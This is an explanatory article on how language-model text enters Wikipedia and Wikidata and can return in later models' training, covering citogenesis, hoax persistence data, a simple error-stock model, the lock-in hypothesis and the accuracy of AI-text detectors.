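# Language models writing into the reference knowledge bases that later train them

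## What are reference knowledge bases, and how do language models learn from them?

A reference knowledge base is a work that people and software consult for facts. The online encyclopedia Wikipedia presents facts in prose articles. Its sister project Wikidata stores them as structured statements, short records such as "this bridge, opening date, 1897", which a program can read without interpreting a sentence. Volunteers write both, and the nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation hosts them. According to Wikimedia Enterprise (2026), the foundation's commercial data service, people view Wikipedia's more than 65 million articles, in over 300 languages, nearly 15 billion times a month.

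Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn much of what they can state about the world from reference knowledge bases. People now use the models to write text for these knowledge bases. Machine-written text is text whose wording a model produced, even if a person later reviewed it. When developers train new models on an encyclopedia that contains such text, those models can learn an earlier model's mistakes as facts. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) warned of such harmful feedback loops.

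### How volunteers write and check them

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and a change usually goes live at once. Other volunteers who notice it then check it against a small set of core policies, including neutral point of view and, more important here, verifiability. Verifiability means that readers must be able to check a claim in a reliable published source, roughly one with editorial control and a reputation for accuracy. Editors name the source in a footnote. An editor who remembers that a bridge opened in 1897 still needs a book or newspaper that gives the year.

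A mistake can't be corrected until someone notices it. According to *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), nearly half of all Wikipedia articles are stubs, very short entries that nobody has yet expanded. An article on a village bridge may go years before a second person reads it closely.

Wikipedia keeps every saved version of a page, with the date and the account that saved it. Editors use this page history to undo bad changes, and researchers use it to study earlier versions. Quaremba and colleagues wanted text free of chatbot writing, so they took the last version of each article from before November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues took the January 1 version for each year from 2018 to 2025 to see how the wording changed. The page history identifies the account that saved a paragraph, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it.

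The Wikimedia Foundation publishes dumps, which are dated copies of all the content of Wikipedia or Wikidata. A dump is not updated, so an error stays in it even if an editor corrects the site the next morning.

### Pretraining, the slow route

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The developer gathers a very large collection of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. If "1897" follows "the footbridge opened in" often enough in the training text, the model will tend to produce 1897 after those words. The date exists only as a tendency spread across the weights, so there is no entry for an editor to correct.

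Models learn a good deal this way. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that its GPT-3 model correctly answered 71.2% of the trivia questions in a test called TriviaQA after seeing some worked examples, without any documents to consult.

The same paper shows how developers favor Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 3 billion of OpenAI's roughly 499 billion tokens of text, or 0.6%, but OpenAI drew 3% of GPT-3's training examples from it. Over the whole run, training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. A sentence in Wikipedia was therefore used nearly eight times as often as a sentence on an average page in that archive. OpenAI deliberately accepted a little overfitting (learning the training text too closely) in exchange for higher-quality training text.

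Later recipes differ more than one might expect. *The Pile* (2021), from the same period as GPT-3, describes an open dataset that combines 22 sources. More recent figures come from fully open projects. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, published its recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the one for the institute's previous model, OLMo 2. Swiss universities documented theirs in *Apertus* (2025). *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) includes a set of small research models.

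| Source | Training mixture | Wikipedia text available | Share of mixture | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | GPT-3, 300 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens | 3% | 3.4 |
| *The Pile* | Whole dataset, 1,254 GiB counting repeats | 6.38 GiB, English | 1.53% | 3 |
| *OLMo-Detect* | OLMo 2 mid-training, in versions of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens | 3.7 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 7.1%, 3.6% and 4.9% | 1, 1 and 4 |
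| *Apertus* | Last of five pretraining stages | 33 billion tokens, many languages | about 1% | at most 1 |
| *Olmo 3* | Pretraining, 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.69 billion tokens, with Wikibooks | 0.04% | about 0.7 |
| *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* | Research models, 60 billion tokens | 3.62 billion tokens | 6.0% | at most 1 |

Wikipedia's share of training data varies mostly because training runs have grown from hundreds of billions of tokens to many trillions, while English Wikipedia comes to between three and four billion tokens in most of these collections. Olmo 3's developers had 3.69 billion tokens of Wikipedia available. They would have had to repeat that text nearly fifty times for it to make up 3% of the model's pretraining data, the share it had in GPT-3's. The Allen Institute notes that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing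 returns.

Developers therefore use reference text late in training. *Olmo 3* says that valuable sources too small to matter among trillions of tokens belong in midtraining, a shorter stage on better text that follows the main one. OLMo 2 trained on its Wikipedia text during pretraining, then up to four more times during midtraining. The Apertus team saved its Wikipedia text for the last tenth of pretraining, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) falls and the mixture shifts to the highest-quality sources.

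Olmo 3's midtraining used Wikipedia less directly. Its developers gave Wikipedia passages to Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and had it write questions and answers about them to train reading comprehension. These pairs supplied 3 billion tokens, 3% of midtraining and more than the 2.51 billion tokens of actual Wikipedia and Wikibooks text in the main training stage. In trials, they raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points. They also meant that Olmo 3 learned from another model's writing about Wikipedia, which can happen even if nobody uses a model to edit the articles.

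The shares in the table probably understate Wikipedia's influence. Other websites copy and paraphrase it, and that text is counted as web pages, which made up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining. Some recipes give no figure for Wikipedia. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) names FineWiki, a Wikipedia dataset, among its sources. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists no separate Wikipedia entry in the text mixture for the successor to Apertus, but that model continues from the weights of the original, which had already learned from Wikipedia.

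This route is slow and tends to remove the evidence for claims, and both features matter for errors. The Wikipedia copy in the training data for Olmo 3, a model from late 2025, dates from March 2023. ChatGPT had appeared only four months earlier, so the copy can hold very little chatbot text, whereas the web pages in the same mixture run to the end of 2024. The Allen Institute also ran the articles through a program that removes markup, the code that formats a page. Editors write their footnotes in that code, so the model probably trained on the claims without their sources.

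Outsiders cannot check any of this for the models that most people use. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones, which anyone can download, and truly open ones, whose makers also release the training data. Xu and colleagues observe that the most capable models are proprietary and that even the strongest downloadable ones typically come without their training data. In 2020, OpenAI published how heavily it weighted Wikipedia in GPT-3's training data, but the developers of today's leading closed models do not publish that figure.

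### Retrieval, the fast route

Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a stored index, fetches passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then uses those passages to write its answer, so an edit to a page can change the answer the same day.

Huang and colleagues recall that early work on this method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, treated Wikipedia as its source of factual knowledge in 2020. In OpenAI's comparison from the same year, the retrieval system from that work correctly answered 44.5% of a set of questions called Natural Questions, while GPT-3, working from its weights, answered 29.9%. The comparison was not quite fair, since the retrieval system had extra training for the task and GPT-3 had seen only a few examples. On TriviaQA,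 another set of questions, GPT-3 scored slightly higher.

Because chatbots take up new Wikipedia edits quickly, promoters now target even obscure articles, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Wiki Education is an American nonprofit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia. At a panel it held on the subject in September 2026, its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, described how AI lets promoters write in a neutral, encyclopedic tone at scale.

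Companies that need the current text in bulk can buy it from Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells three feeds. One returns the latest version of a single article on request, another offers each language edition as a file refreshed every hour, and the third streams changes as they happen. The hourly file can serve for training or for a search index, while the other two make most sense for products that answer questions live. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller firms. Google's deal dates from 2022, and Wikipedia did not give financial details of the agreements, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the January list, but they may still use Wikipedia, since the content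 is also free to download.

### How model output gets in

The simplest way for a language model's text to enter Wikipedia is for a volunteer to ask a chatbot for a paragraph and paste it into an article. Quaremba and colleagues built their tests around three uses that Wikipedia editors had called promising in earlier research: drafting new text, summarizing an article for its opening section, and improving the language. The risk differs among these uses, partly because a model summarizing an existing article is given the facts, while one drafting a new paragraph has to supply them.

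A language model also has to supply footnotes, which it does badly. Ross told the Wiki Education panel that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that tying a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether their writing was coherent and showed some knowledge of the subject, but a chatbot's paragraph meets that standard whether or not its footnotes support its claims.

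Model text also enters through translation, when an editor runs an article from one language edition through a model and saves the result in another. The result can contain mistakes from the original as well as new ones from the translation. Bots, which are accounts that edit automatically under a named operator and for an approved task, can do similar work on thousands of pages, for instance by copying dates from articles into Wikidata. An AI agent chooses its own edits, without a person directing each one. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct part in editing. Kitson (2026) reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Wales thinks newer models fabricate less but that the problem remains "very, very bad".

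Model output can also enter a knowledge base even when the editor hasn't used a model. A volunteer may cite a model-written web page in good faith, or build on machine-written text that is already in an article. One instructor on the Wiki Education panel followed up on student work that an AI detector had flagged, and traced some of the flags to machine-written passages in the articles the students were editing.

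### One sentence round the loop

The village of Corrow and its footbridge are invented, and so is everything that happens to them here. The bridge opened in 1897.

1. An editor who wants to expand the stub about Corrow asks a chatbot for a paragraph of local history. The model's draft includes the sentence "The Corrow footbridge opened in 1887", with a reference to a real county history. That book describes the bridge but gives no date.
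2. The editor pastes in the paragraph and saves it without opening the book. The claim is now a case of failed verification: its source exists but does not support it.
3. The sentence survives. A few people look at the page over the next year, see fluent prose and a footnote to a plausible book that is not online, and move on.
4. Others copy the date. A bot carries it into Wikidata. A travel website uses a model to generate a page about Corrow, and a journalist on the local newspaper takes 1887 from that page for an article about the bridge.
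5. A conscientious editor notices that the footnote is weak, searches for something better, finds the newspaper and cites it. This is circular sourcing, because the support for the claim now leads back, through the newspaper and the travel site, to the claim itself.
6. The date reaches other models. By retrieval this may have begun within hours of step 2. By pretraining it takes longer: a developer downloads a dump and a crawl of the web, and the next model learns from an article, a Wikidata statement, a travel page and a newspaper that all agree.
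7. Somebody asks the new model for a draft about the county's old bridges. It produces 1887, this time with the newspaper as its source, and the draft goes into Wikipedia as in step 2. An editor who now checks the footnote will find the date there.

A single attentive reader can stop the error at step 3, and many invented dates presumably get no further. If someone finds the correct year in the county archive during the first week, one edit fixes the article, and chatbots that retrieve the page soon give the correct year too. After step 6, the same edit still fixes the article, but the newspaper and the travel site still have the wrong year, and the trained model still tends to give 1887 until its developer retrains or replaces it.

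## How does an unsupported claim become a citable fact, and why does it stay?

The wrong date for the Corrow bridge became citable when a well-meaning editor cited a newspaper that had taken the date indirectly from Wikipedia. People were making the same mistake long before chatbots existed, and it has been called citogenesis since 2011.

### Citogenesis

The name comes from xkcd's *Citogenesis*, a strip that Randall Munroe published in his webcomic that November. It puns on "cytogenesis", the formation of cells. The strip has four steps:

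1. Someone types an invented fact into Wikipedia. In the joke, it is that Steven Chu, the US energy secretary at the time, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project.
2. A rushed writer looks Chu up and repeats the detail in a news story.
3. Surprised readers check Wikipedia and flag the claim for review. A passing editor finds the news story and adds it as a citation.
4. Other writers now have a real source, so they repeat the claim, and their articles provide further citations.

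Step 3 starts when readers flag a doubtful claim. Somebody then looks for a source, but the easiest one to find may be a copy of the article. El Louadi (2025) reports in *Can we cite Wikipedia?* that over 604,000 Wikipedia pages had at least one "citation needed" tag in June 2025, so there are many opportunities for this to happen. El Louadi considers the tags a point in Wikipedia's favor because they show readers where evidence is missing. That is fair as long as whoever answers a tag checks where the new source got its information.

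Wikipedia's editors keep a list of citogenesis incidents, and one of the best known concerns the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon. By Wikipedia's account, a 17-year-old student added a private joke to the coati article in July 2008, writing that people also called the animals "Brazilian aardvarks". The nickname stayed in the article for six years. In June 2010, several British newspapers used it in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain, and an editor later cited one of the newspapers in the article as support for the name. Hundreds of websites repeated it, as did books from a few university presses, and by then it was arguably a real nickname because people were using it.

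In 2009, an editor gave 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, in its Wikipedia article. The BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed to people who asked that the watch came out in 1989, but 1991 was hard to remove because Wikipedia's editors normally treat the BBC as a reliable source. Under the verifiability policy, the BBC's published error counted for more than a private letter from someone who knew the correct year. The correct year returned only after KSNV, an American television station, described the case in 2019 as an example of citogenesis, which gave editors a published source for 1989.

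Scholars made such errors well before the web. El Louadi retells how medical writers cited "Dr. O. Uplavici" as an authority on dysentery for 50 years. In 1887, the physician Jaroslav Hlava published an article in Czech titled *O úplavici* ("About Dysentery"). A German journal's summary left out Hlava's name and listed the title as the author. Later writers copied the entry from each other, and a standard index of the zoological literature eventually added "Dr." to the name. Clifford Dobell, a researcher, went back to the original article and exposed the mistake in 1938.

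Wikipedia's verifiability policy prohibits circular sourcing. Editors may not cite Wikipedia articles, websites that mirror Wikipedia, or publications that rely on it. An editor who finds a useful claim in another Wikipedia article has to open the source cited there and cite that instead. Wikipedia does not advertise itself as a reliable source, as the online magazine Input noted in its coverage of a hoax about the supposed inventor of the toaster.

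The rule works well against mirror sites, which reproduce whole articles and are easy to recognize. It is much weaker against a newspaper that has taken one detail from Wikipedia without saying so. To catch that, an editor has to find the date the claim first appeared in the page history and compare it with the newspaper's. If the claim was in Wikipedia first and nobody can find an earlier publication, the newspaper is suspect. The comparison takes a few minutes when the publication has a reliable date, but many web pages don't show when they were last changed.

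### Why copies are not evidence

A second report should make a reader more confident only if it could have differed from the first. The journalist in Corrow would have printed 1887 whether or not the date was right, because the travel site gave that year.

Bayes' rule quantifies this. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

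Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report by someone who investigated independently is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One such report multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second brings them to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a third to 16 to 1, or 94%.

Suppose that the second and third reports are copies of the first. Once the first report exists, the copies are equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so they don't change the odds, and the probability stays at 50%. A reader who mistakes the three reports for independent ones will expect to be wrong about one time in 17 but will be wrong half the time.

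Citogenesis is worse than this, because the first report is also a copy. If the newspaper took the claim from the Wikipedia article a reader is trying to check, every factor is 1, and the claim stays at 20% no matter how many footnotes it has.

Real publications often fall somewhere in between. If a newspaper's fact-checker stops half of all false claims and lets every true one through, a true claim is twice as likely as a false one to get into print, so the factor is 2. Publication by a careful outlet therefore gives a claim some support, even if the reporter started from Wikipedia, but less than a fresh look at the evidence would. Both look the same in a footnote, so an editor will have difficulty telling them apart.

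Theorists of social learning, who study how people form beliefs by observing each other, call this fault "data incest", in which someone receives the same information by several routes and counts it as new each time. In theory, people can correct for this by tracing the routes and subtracting what they share. That is rarely possible on the web, because writers often omit their sources.

### How long false claims last

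An error can be copied only while it remains in place, so its spread depends heavily on how quickly editors find it. In the largest study, *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) gathered 21,218 articles about invented people, events or things that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since November 2007, experienced volunteers have looked over each new article in a process called patrol, reaching 80% of them within an hour. Kumar and colleagues measured how long each hoax lasted between patrol and flagging.

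Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but detection then slowed abruptly. They had caught only 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month, and about one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. After that, its chance of lasting longer kept rising with age.

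Some of this is selection, since editors remove the clumsy hoaxes first and the plausible ones remain. But editors also patrol an article only once. After that, a hoax stays up until a reader comes along who knows the subject and cares enough to act, and the surviving hoaxes get few readers. Among the 1,175 hoaxes that lasted at least a week, the median was three views a day, although 24 hoaxes drew more than 10,000 views each before editors caught them. One of the most elaborate, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" rating for about five years.

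Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. People chose correctly 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They tended to trust well-formatted articles. A program scored 86% on the same pairs by also using evidence outside the text, such as how many other articles mentioned the subject and what else the article's creator had edited.

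These figures are probably too optimistic for an error like the Corrow date. They include only hoaxes that somebody eventually discovered. They also cover whole articles, because Wikipedia has no way of marking a single false fact in an otherwise sound article. The patrol that catches most hoaxes checks new articles rather than new sentences in old ones.

The evidence on single false sentences comes from people who planted errors and waited. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early test by Alexander Halavais, a professor who added small falsehoods, such as an Oscar for film editing for *The Rescuers Down Under*. Halavais expected them to linger, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours. Such a result is hard to interpret if one account added all the errors, because an editor who catches one can open the account's edit history and undo the rest.

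P. D. Magnus, a philosopher of science at the University at Albany, tried to reduce this problem in a test in November and December 2007 by making his edits as hard to link to one another as possible. His *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists all 36 falsehoods he planted, most of them biographical details about famous philosophers. One claimed that Karl Popper, after spending time on a cooperative farm, recommended milking cows as preparation for philosophy. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of the falsehoods and put a warning tag on another three. The other 18, including the one about Popper, were still there and untagged.

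*48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008) gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent articles. Fourteen of the 15 removals on Magnus's list came within the first eight hours, and the other came in the remaining forty. Precautions did not entirely prevent editors from following a trail from one fib to others. Anderson reports that editors patrolling for vandalism fixed 20% to 25% of the fibs, and in two places on the list one editor undid three in a row. A person who pastes in a single wrong date in good faith leaves no such trail, so the removal rate for honest mistakes may well be lower.

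Magnus repeated the test 15 years later and, in the abstract of *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), called the results "surprisingly similar". According to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*, editors removed more than a third of the errors within 48 hours both times. But removing 15 of 36 fibs is compatible with a true removal rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly 60%, so the two tests could have missed a substantial change. The repeat also appeared only nine months after ChatGPT's release, too early to show much effect from machine-written text.

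Magnus removed the surviving fibs after 48 hours, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, relays Gregory Kohs's account of a longer test, in which he put misinformation into 30 articles and 63% of it persisted for weeks or months. That fits Magnus's numbers. If editors remove about 40% of planted errors in the first two days and then mostly stop looking, roughly 60% will still be there weeks later.

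Magnus's list of fibs shows no footnotes, and one editor who removed a fib sent a warning about adding content without a reliable source. A false sentence with a plausible citation doesn't prompt that warning. Researchers have not published an equivalent test using the kind of footnoted errors that chatbots write, though it would be more useful today.

### A simple model of the stock of errors

The number of errors in a reference knowledge base at any moment depends on how fast they arrive, how fast people remove them and how often copying brings them back. The following model is an illustration, not an estimate of Wikipedia's actual errors.

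Suppose that in each period *a* new errors appear, editors remove a share *d* of the existing errors, and copying puts back a number equal to a share *b* of them. A stock of *S* errors then becomes *S* + *a* − *dS* + *bS* in the next period. The stock stops changing when new errors equal net removals, or *a* = (*d* − *b*)*S*, so it settles at *a*/(*d* − *b*).

| Case | *a* | *d* | *b* | Stock settles at |
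|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 100 | 0.25 | 0 | 400 |
| Copying | 100 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| Slower removal, no copying | 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 500 |
| Slower removal, copying | 100 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2,000 |
| Twice as many new errors, copying | 200 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2,000 |
| Copying as fast as removal | 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no limit |

If *b* equals *d*, the stock grows by 100 every period. If *b* is larger than *d*, the growth accelerates. In reality, the growth would eventually stop because an encyclopedia contains a finite number of claims, but the encyclopedia would be useless long before then.

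The table shows that copying makes everything else matter more. Without copying, cutting the removal rate from 0.25 to 0.20 raises the stock by a quarter. With *b* at 0.15, the same cut doubles it. Copying also slows the response to a change. The stock takes between two and three periods to move halfway to its new level without copying, and between six and seven with *b* at 0.15, so someone watching the early periods could easily conclude that little was wrong.

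A claim can return after it has been removed. In 2007, an editor wrote in Wikipedia's rabbit article that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor removed the word in 2010. It returned in 2015, this time with a source from 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit.

The model's weakest assumption is that every error has the same chance of removal. The hoax data and Magnus's list both suggest that many errors disappear immediately and a few hardly ever do. Suppose 100 new errors appear each period, of which 90 have a 90% chance of removal per period and 10 have a 5% chance. Ignoring copying, the stock would settle at 100 short-lived errors and 200 long-lived ones. The long-lived errors would be a tenth of new errors but two-thirds of those a reader meets, and they would have the most time to be copied.

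Language models could change all three quantities. They probably raise *a*, because people can now produce plausible paragraphs on any subject in seconds, and some will contain errors. A better model makes fewer errors per paragraph, but the total can still rise if people paste in many more paragraphs.

Language models probably increase *b* too. In the xkcd strip, each copy needs a rushed writer, but a chatbot can repeat the claim to everyone who asks, and websites that publish model output can turn it into pages for the next editor to find. *Scientific American* points out that AI summaries have no public edit history and that readers can't correct them as they can a sentence on Wikipedia.

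Forces act on *d* in both directions. Models can help editors find errors. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) reports on CLAIRE, a system that uses a language model and retrieval to find claims in the English Wikipedia that conflict with other claims there, and presents both to a human reviewer. The research behind CLAIRE estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts on the English Wikipedia are inconsistent in this way. In the interview that Kitson reported, Wales also suggested that AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. However, a tool that looks for contradictions can't find an error that has spread to every article that mentions the subject, because those articles all agree.

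Unsupported claims may also stay partly because Wikipedia has fewer human readers to correct them. According to *Scientific American*, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views dropped by about 8% over certain months of 2025 compared with 2024. Using Similarweb data, the consulting firm Kepios found that Wikipedia's average monthly visits fell by more than a billion between 2022 and 2025. The foundation and outside researchers attribute part of the decline to AI search, which answers questions without sending people to the site. Visits from AI bots have grown, but bots that collect articles for chatbots do not correct errors in them.

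Wales called the fall in human traffic "meaningful" but "not a disaster", and Kitson reports that Wikipedia is funded by donations and does not depend directly on traffic for its income. But *Scientific American* warns that fewer visitors will mean fewer new editors and slower error correction, while existing editors report struggling with the volume of machine-written text. El Louadi cites a similar argument from Amy Bruckman, who wrote a book on whether to believe Wikipedia, that the more people visit a page, the harder it is to slip something false into it.

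Judging by the hoax data, an 8% fall in readership would probably have a small direct effect. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes with more daily views were caught sooner, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Even if removal fell in exact proportion to readership, *d* would only go from 0.25 to 0.23. The stock in the model would then rise from 400 to about 435 without copying, and from 1,000 to 1,250 with *b* at 0.15. A shrinking supply of new editors is a more serious worry, because its effects would build up over years and reach patrol as well as chance discovery.

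### The lock-in hypothesis

The error-stock model counts claims on pages. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loop involving people's beliefs. Models learn from what people write, people adopt beliefs from the models, and later models learn from those people. They hypothesize that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly shift. Unlike model collapse, the loss of quality in models trained on earlier models' output, this loop requires people to believe what the models write.

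Their mathematical argument is about counting the same evidence twice. A group of *N* members, one language model and *N* − 1 users, tries to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every member takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The users tell the model their current beliefs, and the model combines these into one estimate, which it gives back to all of them. Each user then treats that estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains the user's own earlier belief.

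The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's estimate a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other party's stated confidence in full. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimates converge on the truth if (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, and are certain not to if it is more than 1.

The product is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip round the loop, from the users to the model and back. If it is above 1, the weight of recycled beliefs grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence only at a steady rate. Errors from the first few rounds therefore outweigh all later measurements. In simulations with the product set to 1.1, every group became confident of a wrong number, even though its members kept measuring. The editors of the Casio article were in a similar position, since primary sources kept confirming the 1989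 date but published copies of the 1991 date carried more weight.

The threshold looks easy to cross, since with 100 users and one language model, the weights need to be only slightly above 0.1 each. Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote that lock-in is still not automatic in very large populations, because people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. The formal model also omits forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without learning from people. Qiu and colleagues leave open how those forces interact with the loop.

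They then ran a simulation using words instead of numbers. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority that, unknown to the rest, formed its view by reading theirs. Over 200 rounds, the group's opinions converged and ended near one extreme or the other on all four topics. This is weak evidence about facts, because the topics were matters of opinion, the agents were told how much to trust the authority, and they saw no new evidence from outside the group.

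The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one. On their main measure, variety started to fall faster at all three replacements they could examine.

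Other results were less clear. Over the whole period, variety on those subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People might also converge because a model has given them a correct answer, and the WildChat data can't distinguish that from convergence on an error.

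## How much of Wikipedia is now machine-written, and how accurate is that text?

How quickly new errors reach Wikipedia depends partly on how much machine-written text people add and how much of it is wrong. Wikipedia doesn't record whether an editor used a chatbot, so researchers' estimates mostly depend on the accuracy of AI detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text.

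### How AI detectors work and fail

Some detectors are classifiers trained on texts by people and texts by language models to tell the two apart. Pangram, the commercial detector behind most of the recent figures for Wikipedia, works this way. It splits a text into segments, estimates the probability that each one is machine-written, and combines the results into a label.

Zero-shot detectors need no labeled examples. One of them, the open-source Binoculars, runs two similar language models over a text and measures how improbable the actual words are according to one model, then divides that by how improbable the other model's predictions are according to the first. Language models tend to produce words that other models also rate as probable, so a low ratio suggests machine-written text. The division corrects for subject matter, since an unusual topic makes any text less predictable.

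Binoculars, a detector of machine-written text, can also flag human writing, because people write predictable text too. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff point out in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) that the detector's models trained on Wikipedia, and that it tends to flag human text those models have already seen. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the non-English machine-written text in a multilingual benchmark.

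In *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues tested eight detectors of machine-written text on about 102,000 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. The machine-written texts came from the kinds of tasks that Wikipedia editors might give a chatbot. Detectors that the researchers had trained for this task were right 78% of the time on average. Zero-shot detectors were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

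*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of that work, shows why detectors did so much better in earlier tests. Four ready-made detectors all scored above 93% on articles that a model had written when simply asked for a Wikipedia article on a subject, but between 47% and 73% on realistic editing tasks. A model produces text closer to a person's when it has source passages or an existing article to work from. Detectors trained on the simpler articles had also learned superficial clues, such as the equals signs that mark section headings.

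The *TSM-Bench* results for English vary a good deal with what the model did:

| Task | Binoculars | Best zero-shot detector | Trained detectors, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph of a new section | 57.8% | 75.6% | 86.8% |
| Continuing a person's paragraph | 52.1% | 61.8% | 85.3% |
| Summary at the top of an article | 60.4% | 75.8% | 90.9% |
| Making a paragraph more neutral | 57.1% | 73.8% | 79.7% |
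| Making a single sentence more neutral | 51.9% | 64.2% | 64.0% |

A single machine-written sentence added to an article is therefore very hard to detect with these tools. But neither benchmark included Pangram or its commercial rival GPTZero, and the models that wrote the test texts, such as GPT-4o, are now well out of date.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. An editor runs it on 10,000 texts, of which 2,000 are machine-written. The detector flags 1,600 of the machine-written texts and 80 of the 8,000 human texts, so about 95% of its flags are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 texts are machine-written, it flags 80 of those and 99 of the 9,900 human texts, so about 45% of its flags are right.

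A detector as accurate as the average trained detector in *WETBench* would do much worse. If it misclassified 22% of human-written texts and 22% of machine-written texts, fewer than half of the texts it flagged would be machine-written, even if a fifth of all the texts were. Users can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more machine-written text.

The share of texts a detector flags also differs from the share that are machine-written. In the example, the detector flags 16.8% of texts when the true share is 20%, and 1.8% when the true share is 1%. To recover the true share, one subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the first case, this gives (0.168 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 0.20.

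Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate from articles written before chatbots existed. Its detection rate is much harder to estimate because that requires a collection of real edits known to be machine-written.

### Estimates since 2024

Brooks and colleagues compared 2,909 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 with 2,965 from before March 2022. They set two AI-text detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag about 1% of the older articles. GPTZero then flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.4%, and Binoculars flagged 96. Subtracting the expected 1% of false alarms from GPTZero's figure left 4.4%, which Brooks and colleagues presented as a lower bound. The percentages for German, French and Italian were lower, but the detectors are also weaker in those languages.

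GPTZero and Binoculars flagged 45 of the same new articles and none of the same older ones, so most of their shared flags are probably correct. The limited overlap also suggests that both tools missed many machine-written articles. If their misses were independent, the counts would imply roughly 190 machine-written articles, or 6.5%, of which GPTZero caught about two-thirds and Binoculars about a third. But detectors often miss the same difficult texts, so the true number could be higher.

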